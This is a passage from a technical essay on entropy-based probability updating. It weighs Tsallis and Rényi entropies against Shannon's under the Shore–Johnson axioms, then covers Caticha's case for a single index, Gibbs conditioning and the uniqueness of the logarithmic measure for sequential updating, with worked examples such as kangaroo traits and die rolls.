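3. For α close to 1, this is approximately

   u_i v_j − (α − 1) u_i v_j log u_i log v_j.

The second term in step 3 is the coupling. It vanishes only at α = 1, and no observation justifies it.

Their conclusion is correct, but the formula in step 2 is not the distribution that maximises Tsallis's entropy. If one third of the kangaroos are left-handed and one third drink beer, the formula's four probabilities add up to 1.16 at α = 1/2. Pressé and colleagues allow for rescaling, but after rescaling 36.6% of the kangaroos are left-handed instead of a third. At α = 2, the formula gives left-handed beer drinkers a probability of −1/3. The behaviour near α = 1 doesn't determine the two terms at other values of α. With a uniform prior, the true maximum is the Hellinger table at α = 1/2 and the chi-square table at α = 2, with correlations of +0.048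 and −0.125. The coupling therefore exists and has the sign predicted in step 3, but finding its size requires the full calculation.

The word "nonadditive" in their title is also slightly misleading. They point out themselves that additive entropies can create couplings, and give the example of Burg's entropy, Σ log p. (It is additive once we divide it by the number of states.)

They recommend keeping Shannon's entropy and expressing what is special about a system through the prior or the constraints. A constraint can even produce a power law. If we fix the average of log k for outcomes numbered k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, maximising Shannon's entropy makes each probability proportional to a power of k. The mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot used this constraint in his work on language.

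### Does strong correlation put a system outside the axioms?

Tsallis replies that the independence axiom was never meant for the systems he studies. He says it applies only when we can give information about each part without giving information about how the parts interact, and when the data are at least compatible with independence. His example is a chain of quantum spins at a critical point. The whole chain is in a single pure state with zero entropy, while a block within it is in a mixture of states with positive entropy, and measuring the block affects the rest of the chain.

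In a reply the same year, Pressé and his co-authors argued that the axiom is conditional. It applies to separate information about systems that we have no reason to link, and the full method can handle correlations of any strength. A measured correlation belongs in the constraints. If two magnetic spins agree 80% of the time, for example, maximising Shannon's entropy gives 0.4 to each of the two states in which they agree and 0.1 to each of the others. A correlation known in advance belongs in the prior. For the row of bits with two changes, the prior gives zero probability to rows with any other number of changes, so the first and last bits are always equal. If we then learn that the first bit is 1 with probability 0.8, the logarithmic update gives the last bit the same probability of being 1.

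This is a good answer as far as inference is concerned, because the independence axiom doesn't apply when the prior already links two systems.

Extensivity doesn't help the case for Tsallis's entropy here either, because it concerns the entropy's numerical value, whereas an update depends only on how the entropy ranks distributions. With N² equally likely states, Shannon's entropy H is 2 log N, so exp(H/2) equals N and is extensive. Yet the same distribution maximizes both H and exp(H/2) under every constraint. At α = 1/2, Tsallis's entropy is extensive for these states and Rényi's is not, but the two always give the same updates. Pressé and his co-authors argue more generally that how entropy grows with a system is a result of the inference and should not determine the formula in advance.

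The two sides also disagree about the index α. Pressé and colleagues repeat the complaint that users often fit α to the data instead of deriving it, and add that someone who already has the full distribution may not need to maximise anything. Tsallis lists several cases in which the index has been derived. For the logistic map, a one-line equation, it is about 0.2445 at the onset of chaos. For cold atoms, theory gives it in terms of the depth of the lattice. When nobody can do the calculation, he thinks fitting α is no more harmful than fitting a planet's orbit, which astronomers take from observation even though Newton's laws determine it.

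That is a fair defence of α as a physical quantity. But these derivations start from detailed knowledge of how a system behaves and give properties such as its velocity distribution. They don't show that a person who knew only an average should adopt the same distribution. Tsallis also points out that the steady states of certain nonlinear diffusion equations maximise generalised entropies. Someone who knows that such an equation governs a system should use its steady state, but the equation itself justifies that choice, and they could solve it without using entropy.

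Tsallis objects that Mandelbrot's constraint, which fixes the average of log x, gives a power law that can't be normalised for any exponent. This is true if x can be any positive number, but not if the outcomes are whole numbers. For positive x, we can instead fix the average of log(1 + x) at 1/2, and maximising Shannon's entropy then gives exactly 2/(1 + x)³. His better objection is that any entropy can produce any distribution under a suitable constraint, so choosing a constraint to get a particular curve doesn't explain the curve. Choosing an index to reproduce the curve doesn't explain it either.

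Pressé and colleagues have shown that if the prior treats two systems as independent and the data don't link them, maximising Tsallis's entropy will generally correlate them. They go too far in calling this a failure of basic logical consistency, because that assumes independence should survive by default, which the kangaroo problem leaves open to dispute. Tsallis has shown that his distributions usefully describe many physical systems, and the 2013 argument doesn't contradict that.

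### The separate charge against Rényi's entropy

Oikonomou and Bagci say that Rényi's entropy violates both system independence and subset independence. They are right about system independence if it means that the rule must produce a product distribution, because at a given index Rényi's entropy yields exactly the same correlations in the kangaroo problem as Tsallis's. But if subset independence concerns only the distributions a rule produces, Rényi's entropy must satisfy it whenever Tsallis's does.

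We can check this with three outcomes that have the values 1, 2 and 3 and form one cell of a larger set of possibilities. We learn the cell's total probability and that the average value inside it is 2.2. With no prior and α = 1/2, maximising either Tsallis's or Rényi's entropy divides the cell's probability in the proportions 0.241, 0.318 and 0.441. These proportions don't depend on the cell's total probability or on anything outside the cell, as subset independence requires.

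The two entropies have different Lagrange multipliers, the rate at which the maximum entropy changes as we raise the required average. For these three outcomes taken alone, the multiplier is −0.266 with Tsallis's entropy and −0.155 with Rényi's. In their *Comment on “Rényi entropy yields artificial biases not in the data”*, Jizba and Korbel point out that, in general, an increasing transformation of the entropy rescales the multipliers without changing the maximizing distribution. They also argue that Rényi's entropy has a unique maximum because it is strictly Schur-concave, meaning that it rises when probabilities become more equal. That property isn't sufficient for uniqueness, but the maximum is unique for positive α.

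Oikonomou and Bagci (2019), in *Reply to "Comment on 'Rényi entropy yields artificial biases'"*, repeat that the axioms apply to a formula before anyone maximises it, and add a numerical example. They divide the positive numbers at 1, maximise the entropy on each piece and on the whole range, and check whether the distributions on the two pieces combine to give the distribution on the whole. They do with Shannon's entropy but not with Rényi's at α = 0.55. However, Oikonomou and Bagci use the same multiplier, 0.1, in all three problems, and equal multipliers represent matching information under Shannon's entropy but not under Rényi's.

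For example, the density 2/(1 + x)³ maximises Rényi's entropy at α = 2/3 when the mean is 1. Three quarters of its probability is below 1, with a mean of 1/3, and the rest is above 1, with a mean of 3. If we give each piece its own total and mean, maximising Rényi's entropy reproduces the original density on both. The multiplier is 1 for the whole line, 1.5 for the lower piece and 0.5 for the upper one. Forcing the three multipliers to be equal changes the information, which is why the pieces in their example don't fit.

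The multiplier matters to physicists because in thermodynamics it is normally the inverse of the temperature. Oikonomou and Bagci are right that it can lose this meaning when one entropy is replaced by another. Korbel (2026), in *Foundations of entropy in complex systems*, describes such changes as recalibrations, which keep the distribution but may assign it a different temperature. The choice between Tsallis and Rényi can therefore matter for thermodynamics, even though it doesn't change what anyone should believe about the outcomes.

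Neither side's argument about system independence is quite right. Joint and separate averages agree whenever the joint table has the right row and column totals, and every kangaroo table has those, including the correlated ones. Oikonomou and Bagci are therefore wrong to say that agreement is guaranteed only if p_ij = u_i v_j. Jizba and Korbel report no violation, but that depends on reading the axiom as not requiring a product. Their formula for the joint distribution, from step 2 of the 2013 argument, gives the wrong totals.

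### Escort averages

Many physicists who use Tsallis's entropy also change which average they hold fixed. They calculate the average with the escort distribution of p, whose probabilities are p_i^α / Σ p_j^α. One reason is that a heavy-tailed distribution may have no finite mean. For example, the density 1/(1 + x)² for x ≥ 0 has an infinite mean, but its escort distribution at α = 3/2 is 2/(1 + x)³, which has a mean of 1.

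The change reverses the sign of the exponent. Maximising Tsallis's entropy with an ordinary average gives a power of a + bx with exponent 1/(α − 1), and with an escort average the exponent is 1/(1 − α). The same curve therefore has index α under one convention and 2 − α under the other. Korbel describes a general version of this duality, due to Rudolf Hanel, Stefan Thurner and Murray Gell-Mann. Together with the constraint on log(1 + x), it gives three ways to arrive at 2/(1 + x)³:

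| Entropy maximised | Quantity held fixed |
|---|---|
| Shannon | ordinary average of log(1 + x), at 1/2 |
| Tsallis or Rényi, α = 2/3 | ordinary average of x, at 1 |
| Tsallis or Rényi, α = 4/3 | escort average of x, at 1/2 |

Escort averages don't remove the coupling between unlinked systems. Suppose the escort shares of left-handers and beer drinkers are each one third at α = 1/2. Maximising either entropy then gives a probability of 1/44 to left-handed beer drinkers, 9/44 to each type with only one of the traits, and 25/44 to those with neither. Under these probabilities, only 10% of left-handers drink beer, against 26% of right-handers, a correlation of −0.16. Only 23% of kangaroos are left-handed, which contradicts the data if a count of the animals found that a third were. An escort average is therefore not just another way to state the same information.

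Oikonomou and Bagci conclude that both charges against Rényi's entropy still hold with escort averages. Jizba and Korbel reply that Shore and Johnson wrote their axioms for ordinary averages, and that extending them is an open problem. They add that subset independence might fail, because the usual rule for conditional probabilities doesn't hold for escort distributions. Somazzi and Garlaschelli, who use escort averages in *Learn your entropy from informative data*, accept that their method doesn't satisfy subset independence.

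Abe and Bagci argue in *Constraints and relative entropies in nonextensive statistical mechanics* that Shore and Johnson's axioms favour escort averages. They associate each kind of average with its own relative entropy, and show that only the one for escort averages has the form Σ p h(p/q), which Shore and Johnson's proof requires. The one for ordinary averages is a Bregman divergence, and at index 2 it is the squared Euclidean distance, so they have good reason to reject it. But we can also minimise the measure they keep, the relative Tsallis entropy, under ordinary averages, as in the original kangaroo problem. They also omit the step in Shore and Johnson's proof where system independence determines h, and that step would eliminate the relative Tsallis entropy at every index except 1.

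### How should anyone choose the index?

If different systems need different values of α, a user has to know which to choose. Somazzi and Garlaschelli propose learning α from data. Their axiom that a uniform distribution should give no information about α rules out using Tsallis's entropy to compare values of α. For four equally likely outcomes, Tsallis's entropy changes from 2 at α = 1/2 to 0.75 at α = 2, while Rényi's is log 4, about 1.39, for every α.

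They then choose the index α by maximum likelihood. For each index, they find the maximum entropy curve that best fits the observations, and they keep the index whose curve makes the observations most probable. They tested this on samples of 1,000 values from curves with indices 1, 1.3 and 1.6, and recovered 1.0, 1.3 and 1.6. For a variable with only two possible values, the method can't determine the index, because a curve with any index can match the observed frequency.

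This is a reasonable way to fit a curve, but updating on a constraint is a different task. The method needs a sample of individual values, and a person who knows only an average doesn't have one. We would also get the same curve from the likelihood if we introduced the family without any reference to entropy. The fitted index depends on the convention for averages. A large sample from 2/(1 + x)³ would give an index near 4/3 with escort averages and near 2/3 with ordinary ones. Somazzi and Garlaschelli recognise that both conventions lead to the same distribution, so the index is not a property of the system alone.

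In October 2025, Ferro and colleagues published a practical guide based on this method. The user first works out how the number of possible states grows with the system's size. If it grows exponentially, they should use Shannon's entropy. Otherwise, they should use the wider family and fit α by maximum likelihood.

Their demonstration casts doubt on the link between the two steps. They take a row of 100 bits with four changes, draw 1,000 values for the number of ones from a power law, and obtain an index of 1.82. The number of such rows grows like N⁴, so Tsallis's condition for an extensive entropy would give 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. Neither the fitted value nor its counterpart for ordinary averages, 0.18, is close to that. The fit reflects the power law they sampled from. If every permitted row were equally likely, the best curve would be flat. Every index can produce a flat curve, so the data would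 provide no information about α, even though the number of states would grow just as before.

In the first of the guide's two case studies, a trade barrier separates two countries, and an economist has data on each but none on how they affect each other. Shannon's entropy makes the two economies independent. Ferro and colleagues suggest that a generalised entropy may be more faithful, because the countries still share finite resources and global shocks. We can test this by giving each country two states, boom and slump, with equal prior probabilities. If the data set each country's chance of a boom at one third, α = 1/2 gives a correlation of +0.048 between the booms. If the second country's chance is two thirds instead, the correlation is −0.048, and if it is one half, the correlation is zero. There is no reason to expect the effect of a shared shock to depend on these chances in this way.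 The economist would do better to put a suspected link into the prior, even if its strength is uncertain.

In the second case, two forest plots have Shannon entropies of 1.8 and 1.4. Ferro and colleagues add these to get 3.2, which they convert into e^3.2, or about 25 "effective" species, meaning the number of equally common species that would have the same entropy. After subtracting 0.34 from the sum for the information that the plots share, they get 18 species (it should be 17). But the joint entropy of two plots counts pairs of species, one from each plot. The plots have about 6 and 4 effective species, so the forest they represent can't have more than about 10, however the plots are related. The correction also depends on a figure for the shared information, which the ecologist would have to get from data on both plots because changing the entropy formula doesn't supply it.

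Korbel's June 2026 review takes the same position on the axioms as Jizba and Korbel. It defines system independence to mean that a joint inference gives each system the same probabilities as a separate inference would, and claims that the whole family of Tsallis and Rényi entropies satisfies it. As worded, the claim is false, because adding an unrelated coin changes the probabilities that the Hellinger measure gives even without a prior. At α = 1/2, a quantity with values 1, 2 and 3 and an average of 2.6 gets probabilities of 0.097, 0.206 and 0.697 if we infer it alone, but 0.099, 0.202 and 0.699 if we infer it together with a coin that has a 90% chance of heads.

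Korbel gives more cautious advice on choosing an entropy than the 2025 guide. He says that the shape of an observed distribution is not enough, and that the choice should, where possible, rest on how the system's states are counted, how it evolves, what its constraints are or how it behaves thermodynamically. In one of his examples, a version of Rényi's entropy combined with an exponential average of the energy yields the ordinary exponential distribution. Observing an exponential distribution therefore doesn't prove that Shannon's entropy is the right one, and observing a power law doesn't prove that Tsallis's is. In another example, a small system exchanges energy with a finite reservoir, whose heat capacity determines the index α. This gives α a clear physical meaning, but standard statistical mechanics already yields the power law once the heat capacity is known.

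## Can physics or repeated trials fix the remaining parameter?

The weak independence requirement allows every member of the power family, so fixing η requires further evidence. That evidence might come from the success of statistical physics, which uses the logarithmic measure, or from the frequencies observed in long runs of independent trials.

### From no general theory to a single measure

In 2003 Caticha thought that there was no general rule for updating on constraints, because of the case that favours the reversed relative entropy, in which correlated systems turn out to be independent. Suppose someone gives a kangaroo probability 0.3 of being a left-handed beer drinker, 0.1 of being left-handed only, 0.1 of drinking beer only and 0.5 of having neither trait, so that each trait has probability 0.4. They then learn only that the traits are independent. Under the reversed relative entropy,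 the nearest distribution that makes the traits independent keeps each at 0.4. Under the logarithmic measure, each falls to about 0.326, because that leaves less probability on the two types that the prior made unlikely. It is hard to see why learning that two traits are independent should make both less probable.

No measure gives the natural answer both here and for systems that start out independent, so Caticha concluded that the choice depends on which features of the prior a person most wants to keep. He preferred the logarithmic measure because preserving independence had led to correct inferences about gases, liquids, solids and plasmas, while preserving the separate probabilities did not seem "nearly as useful".

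Three years later, Caticha and Giffin held that only η = 0 survives. Their argument has four steps:

1. The index η belongs either to the person reasoning or to the system they reason about. It can't belong to the person, because people with the same prior and the same information must reach the same posterior.
2. Two independent systems must have the same η, or joint and separate updating would disagree. One system might be on Earth and the other in a distant galaxy.
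3. Any other system that is independent of the one in the distant galaxy must share its η too, even if it is correlated with the first system on Earth. So η is a universal constant.
4. Statistical mechanics succeeds with η = 0, so the constant is 0.

### Must every system share one index?

Step 1 omits the possibility that the index depends on the kind of information. For instance, η could be 0 for information about each system separately and −1 for information about how the systems are correlated. Two people with the same prior and the same information would still agree, and both of Caticha's cases from 2003 would get the right answer.

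A numerical example helps in assessing step 2. Suppose there are two copies of the earlier quantity, which can be 1, 2 or 3, one on Earth and one in the distant galaxy, and we learn that each has mean 2.2. If η = −1/2 suits the copy on Earth, its posterior is (0.258, 0.284, 0.458). If η = 1 suits the distant one, its posterior is (0.213, 0.374, 0.413). A joint update that uses a single index and imposes independence treats both copies alike, so it can't reproduce both posteriors. Caticha and Giffin infer that the indices must have been equal.

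But we could also add the Hellinger measure for the first copy to the chi-square measure for the second, and minimise the sum. Joint updating then gives each copy the same posterior as separate updating. The sum isn't a member of the power family for the joint distribution, but Caticha and Giffin exclude it only by requiring the combined system to have an index of its own, which amounts to assuming one formula covers every system.

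In 2021 Caticha asked how anyone who uses different entropies for different systems would handle a composite system. Adding the entropies of the parts works only while we know that the parts are independent. The sum depends only on each part's own probabilities, so it can't distinguish between joint distributions that differ only in how the parts are correlated. Using two indices is therefore inconvenient, though not inconsistent, because it requires another rule for information that links the systems and an explanation of where that rule comes from.

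Step 3 follows if step 2 is right and every system has some distant system that is independent of it and of everything nearby. Few people would dispute that such distant systems exist.

### Does the success of thermodynamics set η to zero?

In statistical mechanics, a system at temperature T occupies a state of energy ε with a probability proportional to e^(−ε/T), in suitable units. Minimising the logarithmic relative entropy (η = 0) from a uniform prior, with the average energy fixed, gives this distribution. Caticha and Giffin describe the success of η = 0 for systems in or near thermal equilibrium as "an experimental fact without any known exceptions", and they include every case in which temperature is a useful concept.

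That range is very wide, but it leaves out many of the systems for which physicists have proposed other indices. In 2021 Caticha replied that the successful Tsallis distributions also follow from the logarithmic measure under other constraints, so physicists can keep the distributions without the entropies. His opponents can also change the constraint. If we fix the average of e^(−ε/T) at a suitable value, instead of the average energy, minimising chi-square from a uniform prior also gives probabilities proportional to e^(−ε/T). Experiments therefore test an index together with a choice of constraint.

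Caticha (2012), in *Entropic Inference*, chooses the average energy because it is the quantity relevant to thermal equilibrium. He says physicists don't know its value. They treat it as a free parameter, derive a family of distributions labelled by temperature, and then find the temperature with a thermometer or from other data. This is a sensible account of the physics, but it means that the standard example of the method's success doesn't involve someone learning an expected value and revising their beliefs, which is the situation an updating rule is for.

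It is also unclear how a success in physics could settle what a person ought to believe. Caticha answers that judgements about probability are subjective but can still be right or wrong, depending on whether they succeed empirically. On that view, thermodynamics is good evidence for using η = 0 with an energy constraint on a gas. But applying the result to Holmes's suspects requires the universal constant from step 3, which depends on the assumption that one formula covers everything.

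### What changed in 2007 and 2021

Caticha (2007), in *Information and Entropy*, kept the claim that η is universal but replaced thermodynamics with an argument from large numbers of identical systems. Ordinary probability theory gives the answer for such systems without using entropy, and only η = 0 agrees with it. He found the argument much less compelling for singular events, where a large collection of similar cases doesn't exist or would be contrived, and he described it as inductive support, not a full justification. Yet he ended the paper by saying that the alternatives give answers that are "demonstrably wrong" in known cases.

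By 2021 Caticha had gone back to the strong independence requirement, which gives η = 0 without help from physics, and he mentioned the argument from large numbers only as a check in his closing discussion. He also defended universality on practical grounds. If the method varied with the problem, someone who knew little about a system wouldn't know which version to use, and that is when a method is most needed.

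This is a good reason to have a default, but it doesn't favour η = 0, since any fixed η would serve equally well. Someone who knows more about a system can still depart from the default. The argument from repeated trials deserves a closer look because it doesn't depend on preserving independence by default.

### Counting rolls of a die

In a version of an example that Jaynes made famous, a fair die is rolled 1,000 times and the average is 4.5 instead of the expected 3.5. How often did each face come up?

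Minimising the logarithmic measure from a uniform prior gives the faces from one to six probabilities of 0.054, 0.079, 0.114, 0.165, 0.240 and 0.347. Minimising chi-square gives 0.024, 0.081, 0.138, 0.195, 0.252 and 0.310. We can compare the two solutions by counting the sequences of 1,000 rolls that match each one. Counts n₁, …, n₆ that add up to N can occur in N!/(n₁! ⋯ n₆!) different orders, and with a fair die every order is equally probable. Rolls with the counts 54, 79, 114, 166, 240 and 347 average exactly 4.5, and these counts are as close to the logarithmic solution as whole numbers allow. The chi-square counts are 24, 81, 138, 195, 252 and 310. The first set can occur in about 51 million times as many orders as the second.

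The logarithm comes from Stirling's approximation, log n! ≈ n log n − n, which makes the number of orders roughly e^(NH), where N is the number of rolls, H = −Σ f log f, and f is the share of rolls showing each face. H is 1.614 for the logarithmic solution and 1.595 for chi-square, a gap of about 0.018 per roll. Over 1,000 rolls, the logarithmic solution therefore has about e^18, or 66 million, times as many orders, which is close to the ratio from the exact count.

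| Measure | Probabilities of one to six | Entropy gap per roll | Factor against it at 1,000 rolls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic relative entropy | 0.054, 0.079, 0.114, 0.165, 0.240, 0.347 | 0 | 1 |
| Squared Hellinger | 0.064, 0.082, 0.109, 0.151, 0.225, 0.369 | 0.003 | about 15 |
| Reversed relative entropy | 0.071, 0.085, 0.106, 0.140, 0.206, 0.392 | 0.010 | about e^10 |
| Chi-square | 0.024, 0.081, 0.138, 0.195, 0.252, 0.310 | 0.018 | about e^18 |

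The Hellinger solution does much better than chi-square. Given the average, the share of ones in 1,000 rolls has a standard deviation of about 0.6 percentage points around 5.4%. Hellinger's 6.4% is within two standard deviations of that, while chi-square's 2.4% is about five away. With 10,000 rolls the factor against Hellinger grows to about e^27, so every rival solution becomes very improbable with enough rolls.

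### Sanov's theorem and Gibbs conditioning

The same calculation works for any prior. If the outcomes have probabilities q, each order has probability Πq^n, and the chance of seeing frequencies f becomes approximately e^(−ND), where D = Σ f log(f/q) is the logarithmic relative entropy. Sanov's theorem extends this result to sets of frequencies. The probability that N independent draws from q produce frequencies in a given set shrinks at the rate e^(−ND), where D is now the smallest divergence from q within the set.

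A second result, the Gibbs conditioning principle, concerns a single draw. *The Entropy Method in Large Deviation Theory* (2022) states it for independent draws from one distribution q. Suppose we learn only that the observed frequencies lie in a convex set, for instance that the average is at least 4.5. As the number of draws grows, the conditional distribution of the first draw approaches the member of the set nearest to q under the logarithmic measure. The theorem also requires that the smallest divergence be the same with or without the set's boundary. When there are finitely many outcomes, *Gibbs conditioning extended, Boltzmann conditioning introduced* adds that any fixed number of draws behave, in the limit, like independent draws from this nearest distribution.

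The die illustrates this. If two rolls average 4.5, they must be a three and a six or a four and a five, in either order, so the first roll is equally likely to be any of those four faces. The table gives the exact conditional probabilities for the first roll as the number of rolls increases.

| Rolls averaging 4.5 | One | Two | Three | Four | Five | Six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
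| 4 | 0.038 | 0.075 | 0.125 | 0.188 | 0.263 | 0.313 |
| 10 | 0.047 | 0.077 | 0.119 | 0.176 | 0.247 | 0.334 |
| Limit | 0.054 | 0.079 | 0.114 | 0.165 | 0.240 | 0.347 |

With four rolls, ordinary conditioning gives an answer closer to the chi-square solution than to the logarithmic one. This shows that conditioning leads to the logarithmic solution only in the limit of many rolls, though it doesn't support chi-square as a general rule. Someone who knows that the average comes from four rolls should use the row for four rolls.

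*Entropy, concentration, and learning* (2024) gives an identity that measures how far a finite run is from the limit. If A is the event that N rolls average exactly 4.5, and p* is the logarithmic solution, then

(1/N) log Pr(A) = −D(p*, q) − R/N,

where R is the logarithmic relative entropy of the rolls' true joint distribution, given A, from N independent draws from p*. For ten rolls, the left side is −0.429 and D(p*, q) is 0.178, so R/N is about 0.25 per roll. For 1,000 rolls it is about 0.005.

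The version of the theorem for sets with an interior doesn't apply to an exact average, because the set of distributions with a mean of exactly 4.5 has no interior. An odd number of rolls also can't average exactly 4.5. The usual remedy is to condition on a narrow band around that value, as *Macroscopic Determinism in Noninteracting Systems Using Large Deviation Theory* does. *Deviations bounds and conditional principles for thin sets* studies sets with no interior directly.

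None of this needs an axiom about updating. *Gibbs conditioning principle for log-concave independent random variables* (2025) proves a version without using entropy. It bounds the conditional distribution between two others, each of which multiplies the original probabilities by λ^x for a different λ, and lets the two values of λ converge. Conditioning a large number of independent quantities on their sum produces the same exponential form as the logarithmic measure.

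### Which rolls does the theorem describe?

Gibbs conditioning applies to a roll that was part of the average. If we know the die is fair and the rolls are independent, then even after 1,000 rolls averaging 4.5, each face still has probability 1/6 on roll 1,001. So the theorem doesn't support using (0.054, …, 0.347) to predict the next roll, even though its assumptions all hold.

In practice, nobody would keep believing that the die was fair. The probability that 1,000 fair rolls average exactly 4.5 is less than 10^−79, so anyone with even slight doubt about the die should conclude that it is loaded. The average then affects the prediction for the next roll, but only as evidence about the loading, and the prediction depends on which kinds of loading the person thought likely beforehand. The theorem assumes no uncertainty about whether or how the die is loaded.

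A gas fits the theorem much better. Its molecules are like the rolls, the total energy fixes their average energy, and the physicist asks about one of the molecules already counted in the total. *Asymptotic Behavior of a Sequence of Conditional Probability Distributions* (2019) derives the thermal distribution in a similar way, as a limit of ordinary conditional probabilities. This explains well why η = 0 succeeds in thermodynamics, but it also weakens step 4 considerably. If conditioning on the total energy already accounts for the success, the success isn't independent evidence for a rule that also covers cases without many parts.

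### From data to a constraint

The die example also involves a common confusion between an observed average of 4.5, which is a fact about some rolls, and an expected value of 4.5, which is a condition on a person's probabilities. Only the expected value is a constraint of the kind that minimum-divergence updating requires.

Uffink (1996), in *The constraint rule of the maximum entropy principle*, focuses on the rule for turning data into constraints, which users need because applications usually start from data. The usual rule sets expected values equal to observed averages. Uffink argues that Jaynes's justification for this rule is unsatisfactory, and that other rules lead to very different probabilities. He also finds that whether maximum entropy conflicts with Bayesian conditioning depends crucially on which rule is chosen. If he is right, proving that logarithmic relative entropy is the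 correct measure would still leave the posterior undetermined until someone justified the constraint.

Caticha accepted the distinction. He had already written in 2003 that data on sample averages call for Bayes' theorem, and in 2012 he worked out what happens when we follow that advice. Suppose we know that the average score is the relevant quantity, so that the die's probabilities are proportional to e^(−λx) for a score x and some unknown λ. We start with a prior opinion about λ and use the rolls to revise it. At the most probable λ, the expected score is

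observed average − (1/n) × (slope of the log prior at λ),

where n is the number of rolls. If our opinion about λ is a normal distribution centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.2, ten rolls averaging 4.5 give an expected score of about 4.03. A thousand rolls give 4.49. Setting the expected score to 4.5 is therefore a good approximation for the long run and a poor one for the short run.

The data don't determine which average to use either. Suppose ten rolls consist of five threes and five sixes. Their average is 4.5, and using it as the constraint gives a six probability 0.347. But half the rolls were sixes, and using that fraction as the constraint gives a six probability 0.5 and every other face 0.1. Caticha holds that someone with only data has no constraint to impose, so the entropic method gives no answer. *Bayesian Inference and the Principle of Maximum Entropy* (Foley and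 Scharfenaker, 2024) similarly separates data from constraints. Observations enter through the likelihood, and information about expected values restricts the prior, exactly or approximately.

This division avoids a mistake but weakens the link between Sanov's theorem and the updating rule. Sanov's theorem and Gibbs conditioning start from observed frequencies, which Caticha treats as data that call for Bayes' theorem, whereas minimum-divergence updating starts from a condition on expected values, which need not come from any trials.

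### Can imagined trials cover a single case?

A person may learn a constraint about something that happens only once, such as tomorrow's election. Bickel (2015), in *Bayesian revision of a prior given prior-data conflict*, tries to extend Gibbs conditioning to such cases. In one of his examples, a decision maker comes to accept that their probabilities should lie somewhere among those of several experts. Bickel imagines N independent copies of the unknown quantity, all drawn from the person's prior, and conditions on the copies' frequencies lying in the permitted set. N counts imagined copies, not real observations, so it can grow without limit while the real data stay the same. As N grows, the result approaches the logarithmic update.

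Bickel calls such an update coherent if the imagined frequencies meet two conditions. They must average to the person's prior before the new information arrives, and they must converge to a definite distribution after conditioning on it. Independent draws from the prior meet both conditions, but so do other imagined set-ups.

Suppose a three-sided die has faces numbered one to three with equal prior probabilities, and we learn that its expected score is 2.5 or very close to it. Bickel's construction gives (0.116, 0.268, 0.616). Suppose instead that someone picks the die's true chances at random, with every possible set equally likely. Each face still has prior probability 1/3, but conditioning on the same information gives (0.125, 0.250, 0.625).

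Bickel points out that this second construction, which averages over a spread of possible distributions, can change a person's probabilities even when their prior already satisfies the information. But we can remove this fault by making the imagined chances cluster more and more tightly around the prior. If we use an ever higher power of the product of the chances as their density, as with the kangaroos, the prior does not change whenever it satisfies the information. The update then approaches (0.137, 0.226, 0.637), which is again the answer from the reversed relative entropy.

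## Does it matter whether data are processed together or in parts?

Constraints are not the only way to bring information into an update. Statisticians also give each hypothesis a loss L, a number that is larger the worse the hypothesis fits the data, and choose the posterior p that minimises

Σ p L + D(p, q),

the expected loss plus a divergence from the prior q. The loss pulls p towards hypotheses that fit, and the divergence penalises moving away from q.

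With the logarithmic measure, the sum equals Σ p log(p/(q e^(−L))). Apart from a constant, this is the logarithmic relative entropy between p and the distribution we get by rescaling q e^(−L) to total 1, so the sum is smallest when p equals that distribution. If L is minus the logarithm of the likelihood, the probability that a hypothesis gives to the data, then e^(−L) is the likelihood. The update then multiplies the prior by the likelihood and rescales, which is Bayes's theorem. Knoblauch, Jewson and Damoulas (2019), in *Generalized Variational Inference*, credit this result to Csiszár and to Donsker and Varadhan, both in 1975, and to Arnold Zellner, who rediscovered it in 1988.

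The logarithmic update on a mean has the same form, with L = λx, but its λ is whatever value makes the constraint hold. Here we choose the loss in advance, so a second update has no earlier constraint to break.

### Two readings of zero

Suppose an instrument's readings follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and the mean is either 0 or 1, with prior probability 1/2 each. We define the loss for a reading x as its negative log-likelihood, which is ½(x − mean)² after dropping a constant that is the same for both means. A reading of 0 then has a loss of 0 if the mean is 0 and 0.5 if the mean is 1. If we get two readings of 0, we can add their losses and update once, or update on the first reading and use the result as the prior for the second.

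The table gives the probability that the mean is 0. The penalties come from the power family and are scaled so that they are nearly equal for small changes.

| Penalty | After one reading | After two, one at a time | After two, together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half chi-square | 0.625 | 0.742 | 0.750 |
| Logarithmic relative entropy | 0.622 | 0.731 | 0.731 |
| Twice squared Hellinger | 0.620 | 0.725 | 0.719 |
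| Reversed relative entropy | 0.618 | 0.719 | 0.707 |

The logarithmic penalty gives the same answer whether the readings are processed together or one at a time, because its weights multiply together. Each reading multiplies the odds on a mean of 0 by e^0.5, whatever the odds were before, and two readings together multiply them by e^1. Rescaling changes both probabilities by the same factor, so it doesn't change the odds.

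The half chi-square penalty instead multiplies each prior probability by 1 + (expected loss) − L. The expected loss depends on current beliefs, so it changes from 0.25 before the first reading to 0.1875 after it. For a mean of 0, processing the readings one at a time therefore multiplies the prior probability by 1.25 × 1.1875 ≈ 1.484, while processing them together multiplies it by 1.5.

Rényi's divergence does worse. It gives the same updates as the power family under a constraint, but here we weigh the divergence against a loss, so its numerical value matters as well as its ranking of distributions. Half the Rényi divergence at α = 2 gives a probability of 0.758 when we process the readings one at a time, but 1 when we process them together, so two unremarkable readings would make someone certain.

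Small gaps, such as that between 0.742 and 0.750, can accumulate. Cripps (2019), in *Divisible Updating*, points out that evidence can be uninformative as a whole even though each part is informative. Suppose the readings alternate between 0 and 1, so that every pair is balanced. Processing them together leaves the probability that the mean is 0 unchanged at 1/2 under every penalty in the table. Processing them one at a time with half chi-square raises that probability, only because 0 comes first in each pair. It reaches 0.508 after one pair and 0.89 after twenty, and approaches 1 if the pattern continues.

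### The uniqueness theorem

Bissiri and Walker (2012), in *Converting information into probability measures with the Kullback–Leibler divergence*, prove that the logarithmic measure is the only f-divergence, up to a constant factor, for which joint and sequential updating always agree. The central step is short. At the minimum, L + f′(p/q) has the same value for every hypothesis. Let x be the ratio by which the first update changes a hypothesis's probability, and y the ratio for the second. If joint updating agrees, its ratio is xy. The losses add, so

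f′(xy) − f′(x) − f′(y)

must be the same for every hypothesis. Now suppose there are two hypotheses, and the first has a tiny prior probability. The ratios for the other stay close to 1, so the common value is −f′(1), and

f′(xy) = f′(x) + f′(y) − f′(1).

Only a logarithm plus a constant satisfies this for all positive x and y. Shore and Johnson's proof leads to a similar equation in which x and y belong to two separate systems. Here they belong to one set of hypotheses that we update twice, so the theorem needs no premise about unrelated systems.

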